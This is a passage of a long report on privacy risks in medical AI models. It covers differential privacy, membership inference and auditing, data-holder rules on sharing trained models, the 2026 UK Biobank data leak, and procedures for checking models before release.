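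Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the epsilon that can be proved depends heavily on how the privacy losses from all the steps are combined. Abadi and colleagues give an example with the same σ and 1% sampling as the hospital's. After 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data, their accounting method proves an epsilon of about 1.26 with a delta of 0.00001. The best earlier method proved a weaker bound of 9.34 for the same training. Adding up the epsilons of all the steps can give totals above 10,000 for an accurate neural network.

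### The ceiling on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker examines a model and decides whether to flag a patient as a member. Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to flag this patient. If the patient's file was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

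TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and an epsilon of 1, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members. The table shows how quickly this protection weakens as epsilon increases. It omits delta, which is tiny. The last column applies to an employer who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a worker is in a disease registry.

| Epsilon | Most a flag can multiply the odds of membership | Most members an attack can find at 0.1% false positives | Highest certainty after a flag, starting from 10% |
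|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At an epsilon of 8, the formula gives a ceiling of 298%, which is useless because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped lowers the ceiling to 99.97%, which still allows almost any success.

Measured attacks usually achieve far less than the differential privacy bound allows. LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate in a model trained without privacy protection, so being flagged multiplies the odds that a record was in the training data by 84. An epsilon of 8 would allow a factor of 2,981. But 84 is an average over many photographs, and Knolle and colleagues note that membership inference is nearly perfect for some patients. A hospital that uses an epsilon of 8 is relying mostly on attacks staying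 as weak as they are now, at least for its most unusual patients.

The same inequality limits extraction, and here a large epsilon can still help. Suppose a patient's letter contains a random six-digit number, which an attacker would guess one time in a million from a model trained without the letter. An epsilon of 8 lets training on the letter raise that chance at most about 3,000-fold, to 0.3%. A thousand guesses remove the protection, because they would succeed one time in a thousand even without the letter. The guarantee also doesn't protect a diagnosis that an attacker would guess 5% of the time anyway.

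### Measuring the gap

A proof gives an upper limit on epsilon, and the true value may be lower. An audit gives a lower limit by attacking the training procedure and measuring how well the attack does:

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

If an attack finds 5% of members with a 0.1% false positive rate, after allowing for sampling error, epsilon is at least ln(50), or about 3.9. If the developer claimed an epsilon of 1, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

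Measuring the two rates used to require hundreds or thousands of training runs. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to do it with one. The auditor prepares many test records, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses which records were included, skipping the doubtful ones. If epsilon is 1, the auditor should get at most 73% of the guesses right, and if it is 4, at most 98%. In an audit of an image model with a proven limit of 4, the method showed that epsilon was at least 1.8.

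The gap between 1.8 and 4 could come from an overly cautious proof or a weak audit. Other work mostly points to weak audits. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), the auditor sees every update during training and can insert made-up gradients. The audit's estimate then nearly matches the proven epsilon, even on ordinary datasets. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a one-run audit that recovers 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit.

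Releasing only a model's final weights, and hiding the intermediate training steps, may not lower the privacy risk much. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that audits have come within about 30% of the proven limit under a range of conditions, including some where the auditor sees only the final model. These audits use test records that are especially easy to detect, such as images with the wrong label. Most patients' records would be harder to detect, but a few may be almost as unusual as the test records.

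Modi and colleagues propose leaving out the records that look most like outliers during training. This brought the measured epsilon close to 0 with little loss of accuracy but left the proven limit unchanged. They warn that the measured epsilon covers only known attacks. In a hospital the outliers would often be patients with rare diseases, so the method could make the model worse for them. Modi and colleagues found this effect mild when minority groups were large enough or when they filtered out few records.

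A regulator or patients' group usually has no control over training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) audits a finished model using records known to be in its training data and others known not to be. It estimates how well someone could tell the two groups apart without the model, for example by the age of the texts, and subtracts this from the audit's result. Many of the early membership tests on language models skipped this step.

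### What private training costs

Training adds noise to every weight, so the total noise grows with the size of the model. In a model with a million weights, the noise in the hospital example would have a length of about 10, while the signal from the patients' data can have a length of at most 1. Larger batches reduce the noise but need more computing. Capping also removes the most from the largest gradients, which tend to come from patients the model predicts badly. These are often the rare cases that, by Feldman's argument, a model most needs to memorise.

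*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion weights, trained from scratch with differential privacy at an epsilon of at most 2. The model learned from the same mixture of text as Google's earlier Gemma 2. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, spread over 2,048 specialised chips. To show how differential privacy affects performance, the table compares the model's test scores with those of two models trained without it.

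| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights (2025) | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma performs roughly as well as a model from about six years earlier. Its trivia score fell furthest, perhaps because many trivia answers appear in only a few training passages. However, when the researchers gave it 50-token openings from about a million training passages, they detected no exact or approximate memorised continuations, while every non-private Gemma they compared it with had memorised some.

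The accuracy that medical models lose under differential privacy varies widely. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat et al., 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that models usually stay useful at an epsilon of about 10 but often lose much of their accuracy near 1, especially if the dataset is small. In one chest X-ray study, the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one) fell from 89.7% to 87.4% at an epsilon of 7.9 and to 84.0% at 0.5. In a study of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 43% at an epsilon of 3. Few studies checked whether accuracy fell more for some groups of patients than for others, but several of those that did found wider gaps between groups.

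The performance a model loses under differential privacy depends largely on the weights it starts training from. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. The table gives the average AUC across the collections. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

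| What the model had learned from beforehand | AUC without privacy | AUC at an epsilon of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 84.6% | 66.8% |
| Unlabelled everyday photographs | 85.7% | 73.2% |
| Other chest X-rays, with private training | 84.4% | 77.2% |
| Other chest X-rays, with ordinary training | 87.1% | 82.1% |

Starting from the best pretrained model loses only 5 percentage points, but the X-rays that model was first trained on also came from patients, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. Protecting those patients too loses about 5 more points. A hospital could reasonably start from a model trained on public photographs, but starting from one trained on another hospital's scans may only move the risk to that hospital's patients.

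Some newer methods lose less accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a skin-image model with an epsilon of 1 whose accuracy is within 5% of its non-private counterpart's.

Less memorisation can also improve care. Knolle and colleagues simulated patients returning to a hospital with a new condition and found that a model trained on a patient's earlier records was more likely to miss the condition than one trained without any of that patient's records. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest.

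### One record is not always one person

The guarantee compares datasets that differ by one record, and whoever trains the model chooses what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a passage of 1,024 tokens. A long document may fill several records, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately.

If a patient has k records, the guarantee weakens because the patient's epsilon can be up to k times the stated one. At an epsilon of 1 per letter, an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate could identify at most about 15% of members with five letters each, compared with 0.27% of members with one letter. For the patient with 40 letters, the formula provides no guarantee of protection.

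Knolle and colleagues compared per-recording and per-patient guarantees on models that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). With the per-recording guarantee, training on a patient's earlier recordings still detectably changed the predictions for a substantial share of later ones, even at an epsilon of 1. With the per-patient guarantee, they found at most two affected later recordings in one collection and none in a larger one, at every epsilon up to 1,000. They protected whole patients by keeping only each patient's latest recording, which probably reduced accuracy more than necessary.

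Patient-level differential privacy still fails if the database lists the same person twice under different numbers. Relatives are a harder problem. If a woman withdraws her genome from a study but her brother stays in, the model can still learn about the DNA they share. A data holder could protect the whole family as one unit, but would need to know who is related to whom and add more noise.

### What else it leaves exposed

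Differential privacy does not hide patterns that hold across a population, so the warfarin attack would still work against an accurate private model. It also does not hide statistics of the whole dataset, such as the hospital's infection rate.

Privacy loss also adds up across releases. If ten research groups each publish a model trained on the same patients with an epsilon of 1, the guarantee for the ten together may be as weak as an epsilon of 10. The data holder therefore needs to track the total privacy loss for the dataset across all projects. This is a reason to limit how many models are released, or to make each one more private, but not to limit how many people analyse the data where it is held.

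The guarantee also depends on correct code and a correct proof. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that many programs don't match the usual proof. The proof covers the noisy total of the gradients, but the programs then divide this total by the batch size. Adding one record changes the divisor slightly, so it also changes the size of the noise, and in a model with many weights an attacker can measure that change. In some cases, an attack that catches half the members would have a false-positive rate below 20%, although the claimed guarantee implied a rate above 40%. Wang and colleagues audited four published methods, three of which used Meta's Opacus library, and all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. These were small tests of single training steps, so they don't show how much a full-sized model would leak. A hospital should still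 ask which version of the software a researcher used and which analysis produced the epsilon.

### Cheaper measures

Removing duplicates from the training data protects the patients whose details appear most often. The Pythia comparison showed that this must include repeated passages as well as identical files. Removing duplicates does little for a patient whose details appear in a single unusual letter, particularly if the hospital fine-tunes a model with several passes over a small collection.

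Google filtered some personal information out of Gemma 2's training data, but the model still memorised some of the remaining text. VaultGemma used the same filters and had no detectable memorisation, so differentially private training probably accounts for the difference.

An output filter blocks any reply that matches the training data. It stops accidental exact copies in a service the hospital runs, but a letter with one word changed may get through. The filter can also leak information, because an attacker who types part of a letter and sees the reply blocked learns that the letter was in the training data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

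Reducing overfitting takes little effort and often improves accuracy. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Yeom and colleagues that links an attacker's advantage to the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. Closing the gap weakens simple attacks that use a single threshold for everyone. It protects unusual patients less, because the average gap can be small even when the gap for some individual examples is large, as happened with GPT-2.

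None of these measures limits how well an untried attack could work. They can still be the better choice for a model that stays inside a secure environment, where a large loss of accuracy would be hard to justify.

### When the model can leave and the data cannot

A model trained with differential privacy can be safe to publish even when its training data must stay restricted. The case for publishing the readmission model would be strong if the hospital applied the guarantee to each patient's full set of records, kept epsilon near 1, counted every earlier release from the same records toward the privacy budget, and had someone audit the code. The doctor at the other hospital could then have the weights without query limits. This would remove most of the reason for step 4 of the five-step argument, because an outsider with the model could learn very little about any one patient.

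How small epsilon must be depends on what needs protecting. For an HIV clinic's dataset, where membership itself is sensitive, an epsilon of 8 would guarantee almost nothing. For a national dataset that includes nearly everyone, membership reveals little, and a larger epsilon may be enough to protect addresses and identity numbers, though not diagnoses that are easy to guess. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* calls the choice of epsilon a matter of policy, since we can calculate how much risk a given value allows but not how much risk patients should bear.

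A model trained with strong differential privacy may be too inaccurate to be worth releasing. A hospital with 40,000 patients might find that its model is useful at an epsilon of 10 but useless at 1, where the privacy guarantee is stronger. It could then pool records with other hospitals, keep the more accurate model in-house, or allow only limited queries. NIH has not settled how to handle this problem for genomic data, and its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked researchers which privacy techniques might work.

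## Rules on who may train, share and keep a model

NIH had already forbidden researchers to share generative models trained on its controlled genomic data when it asked them about privacy techniques in May 2025. Other data holders have also had to write rules before anyone could tell them how much a given model leaks about its training data, and their rules differ greatly.

### NIH treats the model as data

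Researchers who use NIH's controlled genomic data agree not to share the data, or anything derived from it, with anyone not named in their application. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a March 2025 NIH notice, classifies generative models trained on the data, including their weights, as such derivatives. Approved users may still train a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. To keep using a model, they must renew the project.

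The notice applies step 4 of the five-step argument in full, repeating NIH's 2008 decision to restrict access to tables of averages as tightly as access to genotypes. The notice does not make the data itself harder to get, so NIH did not take step 5.

The rule is easy to apply but crude. It covers only generative models, although a nearest-neighbour model, which stores its training records, can expose far more than a generative model trained in a single pass over a large dataset. It also treats a model with a differential privacy guarantee of epsilon = 1 the same as a model with no privacy guarantee.

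NIH presented the ban as temporary. In its call for evidence, which closed on 16 July 2025, NIH asked how serious the risk of leakage is for large-scale human genomic data, and what could reduce it. It listed two papers on attacks against language models and three reviews as examples of research. None of the five tested a model trained on human genomes, which is the case the ban addresses.

In December 2025, NIH published a draft policy on controlled-access data (NIH 2025) and asked for comments by 18 March 2026. The draft would require access controls on certain kinds of data in NIH-funded research, including genomes, protein measurements, personal health data and images of the head or face. Researchers could share these openly only if participants had explicitly consented and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed it. A repository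 that only asks users to register would not count as controlled. However, NIH may advise that genomic summary results, the tables it reopened in 2018, typically need no controls.

The draft sets no rule for generative models. Its most closely related proposal covers imputation servers. A cheap genetic test reads only some of a person's markers, and an imputation server fills in the rest by comparing them with a panel of more complete genomes. NIH currently allows such servers to use its controlled data only in limited cases, such as a server run by its heart, lung and blood institute. Users upload genotypes, receive encrypted results and never see the panel, and the server deletes the data after seven days. NIH asked whether approved users should be allowed to run their own servers if they protect the panel against known attacks, meet NIH's security standards, and have a federal agency fund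 or operate the server.

An imputation server lets users query a resource built from controlled data. If NIH allows this for a panel of actual genomes, it seems to have little reason to refuse it for a generative model, which holds much less information about each person.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to explicitly support AI development within controlled-access environments, and to avoid security standards so detailed that poorer institutions can't meet them. NIH has posted the replies in its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). Adopting the draft as written would not end the ban on sharing models, because NIH said in March 2025 that the ban would last until the agency issued guidance specifically on generative models.

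### Four sets of rules

The table compares NIH with three British data holders. UK LLC is a TRE that links long-running population studies to health and other official records, and its row gives the May 2026 policy. The UK Biobank row follows UK Biobank's undated *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, which does not mention the closure of its platform in April 2026.

| Data holder | Who may train | May outside models come in? | May trained models go out? | At the project's end |
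|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (generative models, genomic data) | Approved users, if NIH has approved the use | The notice sets no limit, but users may not enter the data into public AI tools | Only to collaborators who are also approved users | The researcher must give up the model or renew the project |
| UK LLC | Researchers whose approved application covers AI methods | No | No | The model stays inside |
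| Genomics England | Researchers on a registered, approved project | Yes, after review | No, only test statistics and suitable outputs | The model stays inside |
| UK Biobank | Approved researchers | The AI guidance sets no rule | Yes, unless the model could reproduce or generate participant-level data | The researcher keeps the model and gives UK Biobank the weights |

The rules differ most clearly on what happens to the weights when a project ends (last column). NIH doesn't let the researcher keep them, while UK Biobank wants a copy to offer to other researchers.

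UK LLC's rule is the strictest on models and probably the safest. Its ban on imports covers pre-trained and partly trained models, weights and training materials, so it keeps out tampered base models that can cause an honest researcher's model to leak its training data. But it also means everyone has to train from scratch. The chest X-ray models trained from scratch did far worse than the pretrained ones, even without privacy protection. A researcher who wanted a language model to sort free-text answers would be worse off still, because a few population studies don't contain enough text to train a decent one.

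A researcher who wants to add AI to a project UK LLC has already approved also has to submit a new application, because they need ethics approval for a novel or contentious method. UK LLC expects to loosen the rule on imports after consulting the studies, the owners of the linked data and members of the public, but it hasn't said the same about exports.

Genomics England lets researchers bring in a model trained elsewhere once staff have reviewed it, train it further on one group of participants, apply it to another group, and export the results. They cannot register a project whose aim is to train a model and export it. These rules suit a geneticist who wants to know which variants matter, but not a doctor who needs the model itself, for example to predict readmissions.

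Some trusted research environments (TREs) decide each request to move a model separately. At HIC, a Scottish research data service, staff from several teams may have to assess a request, according to its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. HIC counts even a transfer between two projects inside its TRE as one export and one import. The two projects may have permission for different data, so a model that moves between them could carry records to people with no right to see them.

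### UK Biobank's test

UK Biobank lets researchers give a trained model to third parties unless someone could use it to retrieve copies of participants' data, to generate equivalent data, "actual or synthetic", or to do roughly what they could have done with the data itself. It considers a model that allows any of these uses equivalent to direct access to the records.

The ban on retrieving copies deals with extraction. The ban on generating equivalent data is much broader, because it covers a model that invents realistic participants even if none of them resembles a particular real one. Differential privacy would not help such a model comply, since the better a model learns the general patterns, the closer its invented data is to the real data. The patient-history model that Stibbe and colleagues tested would presumably fail too, though their tests found very little memorisation. UK Biobank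 may have reasons for this ban other than privacy, since fewer people would need to apply for the real data if anyone could download a generator of convincing participants.

The test is also too narrow, because it leaves out membership inference. That matters for a model trained only on the volunteers with schizophrenia. A simple yes-or-no classifier trained on them could easily pass the test.

UK Biobank lets the researcher who built a model decide whether it meets the rules, without requiring them to run a privacy attack on it first. Few medical researchers would know how to run one. The random forests that Knolle and colleagues trained changed their predictions detectably for 93.5% of the patients in their training data, and checking only the models' accuracy on new patients would not have revealed this.

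### Typing data into a chatbot

A researcher can also put confidential records into a model by pasting them into a prompt. NIH's notice forbids entering controlled data into public AI tools, and UK Biobank has a similar ban. *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data*, from the ICPSR data archive at the University of Michigan, describes rules for several long-running American studies of health and ageing. One of them, NSHAP, bans uploads to public chatbots because a company that keeps the data could train on it. For the public version of its data, NSHAP considers case-by-case requests to use tools that a university licenses on condition that the supplier keeps nothing. For the restricted version, it will consider only models that run on an isolated machine or secure network.

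The ban on public chatbots covers even the files that NSHAP releases for public use, because uploading them counts as redistribution, which users have promised not to do. The ban restricts what approved users do with the data without reducing the number of approved users. It is nearly impossible to enforce once the files are on a researcher's laptop, whereas a TRE can block the connection.

### When European law counts a model as personal data

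These rules are terms that a data holder sets. European data protection law also applies, but only to personal data, so it covers sharing a model only if the model's weights count as personal data. In that case, a hospital that emails its readmission model to a doctor elsewhere is disclosing patients' data and needs a legal basis.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, says that whether a model is anonymous should be assessed model by model, according to how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Much of the evidence from attacks is therefore relevant, including how the results change when the attacker has the weights. The opinion also says that if a developer broke the law in training a model, a regulator can order it to delete the unlawfully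 used data or even the model. If the developer has made the model anonymous, however, data protection law no longer applies to the model's later use.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper of July 2024. It argued that a large language model doesn't store personal data, only numerical relationships between tokens, which are mostly fragments of words and don't identify anyone on their own. It also doubted that extraction attacks change this, because they can take disproportionate effort. The authority concluded that people can demand correction or deletion of a chatbot's output but not of the model itself, and that unlawful training does not automatically make using the model unlawful.

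Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak. A zip file of discharge letters doesn't contain whole words either, but it plainly contains personal data because anyone can get the letters back. GPT-2's weights were also only numbers, and researchers still extracted private contact details from them. Whether someone can recover the information matters more than how it is stored. Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger. If reaching a particular letter would take an astronomical number of attempts, it makes little sense to say that a chatbot user has access to it. The EDPB's test can account for this because it also depends on what people are reasonably likely to do, and it has the advantage of allowing a different answer for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 letters.

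Two later court decisions support different conclusions. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board, that pseudonymised data (data with a code in place of the name) is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because that can depend on whether the holder could reasonably identify the people. By analogy, the same weights might be personal data for the hospital, which has the original letters to compare them with, but not for the doctor. The German ruling on song lyrics, two months later, was a copyright case and doesn't bind a privacy regulator, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stores only relationships between fragments.

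In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the more flexible reading of "personal data" into law, as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected in February 2026. If legislators adopted the change, more data holders could treat a released model as not covered by the law, and protection would depend more on their own contracts.

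### The UK Biobank incident

All the rules on models assume that the data itself is under control. In April 2026 UK Biobank discovered that it had lost control of its data, and the people responsible had not needed to extract it from a model.

UK Biobank began sending approved researchers copies of its data in 2012. In mid-2024 it moved nearly all researchers to a cloud platform, and by the end of August it had blocked downloads of its own data files there. Researchers could still download the results of their analyses. UK Biobank's policy forbade them to include participants' records in these files, but no person or program checked the files before download.

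On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed to say that UK Biobank data was for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers, according to an investigation by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of them described tables covering all 500,000 participants, with diagnosis codes. The records contained no names or addresses.

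UK Biobank traced the first listing to a project at a Chinese hospital. The project's lead researcher reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's account, exported the data and put it up for sale. In the third case, a temporary employee at another hospital had done much the same. In the second case, a screenshot in the listing matched the data given to one approved project, but the dataset behind the listing matched the data given to another, and nobody has explained the mismatch. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the sellers altered the tables before exporting them, which would have let them pass as results.

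Much of this rests on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, and the committee says it had little opportunity to check. It believes nobody bought the data. Alibaba took the listings down. UK Biobank barred the institutions it held responsible and closed the platform to researchers everywhere at the government's request. A minister told the House of Commons on 23 April that new guidance on controlling research data would follow soon (UK government, *Oral statement to Parliament*, 2026).

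medConfidential had already complained a month earlier, in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), that the platform claimed to be a TRE "seemingly without output checking". In 2025 UK Biobank had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep GP records off the platform until it had a checking system, and it was buying one. So it had accepted that the platform wasn't safe enough for GP records while it continued to offer hospital diagnoses there.

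### Reopening in stages

Professor Sir Rory Collins, who runs UK Biobank, announced a phased reopening from September (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). Researchers would not be able to download results at first. Manual checks with limited capacity would start later in the year, and an automated system was due by early 2027. All projects would get an extra six months to make up for the closure.

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets further conditions. Outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, and the public bodies that supply health records must be satisfied with it. UK Biobank will control downloads and also uploads from untrusted sources. Institutions must also show that they have deleted the data from finished projects, which UK Biobank hopes will deal with copies it sent out in earlier years.

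Users were still asking on 14 September when they would regain access. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, describes the dataset as reopening in stages and lists what researchers may take off the platform among the topics.

### Copying the data or attacking a model

The sellers had more complete and reliable data than any attack on a model could have produced. The first listing offered a row for every participant, with no need to guess which rows were genuine. A membership attack that finds 5% of members would identify about 25,000 of the 500,000 participants, and the attacker would learn only that they had taken part. Extraction from a small fine-tuned model can recover much more, but it still requires some skill and a prompt with the right opening words, whereas the postgraduate needed a colleague's password.

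A data holder with limited money should probably spend it on securing accounts and controlling exports before addressing membership inference. Model leaks still matter, because anyone can attack a published model, whereas a data thief first has to get into the platform. Once thousands of people have downloaded a vulnerable model, UK Biobank can't undo the exposure by asking a site like Alibaba to take down a listing.

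Better checks on tables may also make models more attractive to thieves. The committee is too confident in expecting that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once output checking is in place. Checkers can recognise a table with half a million rows, but they would find it much harder to detect the same rows encoded in a neural network's weights by the method Song and colleagues demonstrated. Nobody needed that method in April, because an altered table got through without being stopped.

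The incident is also the best real evidence yet for step 5, because it involved misuse from inside approved institutions rather than a laboratory demonstration. But the two people identified were not approved researchers, so vetting applicants more carefully would not have caught them. Approving fewer people would have left fewer accounts to borrow, but checking at login that the person using an account is its owner would also have made borrowing harder, without blocking any research. The closure shows the harm of restricting access for everyone, since every honest project lost months of work because of a few dishonest people.

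Nobody knows how common such thefts are. UK Biobank knows of three suspicious listings in 14 years of research access, on a platform with thousands of project workspaces, but it found these because the sellers advertised. Someone who exported the tables for an employer, or kept them for private use, would have left no listing. UK Biobank is now reviewing logs dating back to mid-2024 and may find more cases.

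Inoue sensibly identifies the problem as data travelling beyond approved research, rather than international collaboration or commercial involvement as such. On that view, banning a country's researchers would be a poor substitute for monitoring what data leaves.

### Britain's guidance of July 2026

The UK government published the promised guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), on 2 July, and ministers summarised it for Parliament in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026). The guidance applies to four publicly funded holders that give outsiders access to human genomic data: Genomics England, Our Future Health, UK Biobank and the NIHR BioResource.

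The guidance follows the Five Safes framework. Researchers should work inside a secure environment with an "airlock", a checkpoint that controls which data and tools may enter or leave. Holders should vet the individual and the organisation behind the project, and should not normally approve anyone with a history of data breaches or misuse. Projects have to aim to improve health or provide a wider public benefit. Holders also have to guard against insiders.

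Most of these rules concern who users are and where they are based, and the British government justifies them by national and economic security as well as privacy. If a user is in a country whose data protection law Britain hasn't recognised as adequate, the data holder must complete a risk assessment before granting access. The United States has gone further, and the NIH bars institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access repositories.

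The ministers' summary doesn't mention trained models. An airlock for data and tools would have to handle models entering or leaving, but the summary doesn't specify what evidence a data holder should require before letting one through. UK Biobank currently has researchers assess their own models, which seems hard to reconcile with an airlock that someone else controls. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) welcomes the guidance but adds that technical safeguards are only one part of research governance, and that a project's sponsor should keep oversight of how its researchers use the data.

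### Data that is dangerous to learn from

Some datasets call for restrictions even though they contain no personal data that could leak. For example, a model trained on a table showing which mutations help a virus spread between people could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

In February 2026, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science*, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs. The great majority of biological data would stay open. Controls would tighten for a narrow band of new data, and the strictest would apply to data that links changes in a virus to traits such as how easily it spreads.

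The proposal rests on what models learn to do, not on leakage of their training data. Differential privacy doesn't help, because the danger here is the general pattern the model learns. A test could find no memorised passages in a model that had learned the dangerous capability. Step 5 also becomes a much stronger conclusion, because who trains the model matters even before it is shared. An approved medical researcher who trains a leaky model does no harm until it reaches somebody else, but a person who trains a virus-design model already has the dangerous capability.

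Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model predicts them poorly. This may also be why the extraction attack of October 2026 recovered only plasmids and viruses of bacteria, since a model can't leak data it wasn't trained on. But Evo 2's weights are public, and in 2025 James Black and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version on 110 viruses that infect humans, which restored some of the missing ability.

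That experiment supports restricting data, because leaving data out of one model achieves little if anyone can download them and add them back. But the virus sequences it used were already public, which shows that restriction would come late for much of what is already known. Bloomfield and colleagues concede this by focusing on new data, which is probably right. A hospital can at least try to get its files back from a researcher who has finished with them, but nobody can retrieve a genome that has been on the open web for twenty years.

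## Checking a model before it leaves a secure environment

A released model is as hard to take back as a published genome, so a data holder must decide beforehand whether to release it. Genomics England and UK LLC banned all model exports. The alternative is to examine each model and release only those that reveal little about their training data.

### Why the usual checks fail

Staff who check a table look for small counts. In an example from Ritchie and colleagues, a table shows that one female accountant from Cornwall died of a new Covid variant, and her neighbours can work out who she was. TREs therefore do not release any cell that counts fewer than a minimum number of people. For regressions, they typically want at least ten more records than coefficients, as Preen and Smith (2025) explain in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*.

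A logistic regression with 50 weights, trained on 40,000 patients, easily passes that test. A neural network with a million weights fails it, as would nearly every other neural network, including those with no detectable leaks, so the rule doesn't help distinguish networks that leak from those that don't.

A checker can apply cell counts to a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups through a series of questions, because each final group is like a cell in a table. In a random forest, however, one tree might put a patient in a group of 12 and another might put the same patient in a group of 15, and this patient may be the only one in both. Nobody can check every such overlap by hand in a forest of 100 trees.

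The files of some models, such as nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines, contain patients' records. A simple regression file can also contain them by accident, because the standard regression function in the statistics program R saves its training data with the model. A researcher who exported that file could send out the whole dataset while believing the file contained only 50 numbers.

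### The procedure

The GRAIMATTER project brought together specialists in machine learning, data protection law and output checking. It worked out a full procedure for reviewing models in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). DARE UK is a public programme that funds shared systems for research on sensitive data. In outline, the procedure goes like this:

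1. Before the project starts, the researchers and the TRE discuss which facts in the data are sensitive, and the data's owner approves a limit on risk.
2. The TRE sets aside some patients' records and never shows them to the researchers. It sets aside whole patients, since otherwise letters about one person could end up on both sides.
3. The researchers train the model, preferably with software that warns them about risky settings.
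4. They hand over the model, the training code and a description of the inputs.
5. Staff inspect the file and attack the model, using the training patients as members and the set-aside patients as non-members.
6. Staff approve the model or refuse it, in which case the researchers can retrain and try again. The TRE keeps a copy of the software behind any model it releases, so that it can rebuild the model if someone later finds a problem.

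*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for steps 3 and 5. The training tool works like the software researchers already use, but it checks their settings against a list that only TRE staff can edit. For example, a widely used Python library lets a decision tree create groups of one patient by default. No checker would allow a table with a cell that small, and SACRO-ML lets a TRE set a higher minimum. It also uses a differentially private version of the training method where one exists, and detects if someone has changed a setting without retraining the model.

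The attack tool includes LiRA, which compares the model with reference models, some trained with a given record and some without it. A "worst-case" membership attack gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage by training a classifier on the model's own outputs for patients known to be in or out of the training data, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate the model.

For attribute inference, SACRO-ML removes one fact from a patient's record, tries every possible value, and sees which makes the model most confident. It makes a guess only if one value (or one unbroken range, for something like weight) stands out, and otherwise answers "don't know". It then computes

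attribute risk ratio = share of training patients guessed correctly / share of set-aside patients guessed correctly

If the attack correctly fills in alcohol dependence for 6% of the training patients and 4% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. Smith and colleagues count only a ratio above 1 as a leak, because any useful model lets people guess correctly about some patients outside the training data. But the ratio is an average. With 30,000 training patients and shares of 4.1% and 4.0%, it would be barely above 1, but the difference would be about 30 people.

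DARE UK recommends several checks because each one misses something:

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy on set-aside patients with the researchers' own figure | Overfitting, or a mistaken report | Memorisation of a few unusual patients |
| Compare the file's size with the data's | A file that includes the dataset | Records hidden in a neural network's spare digits |
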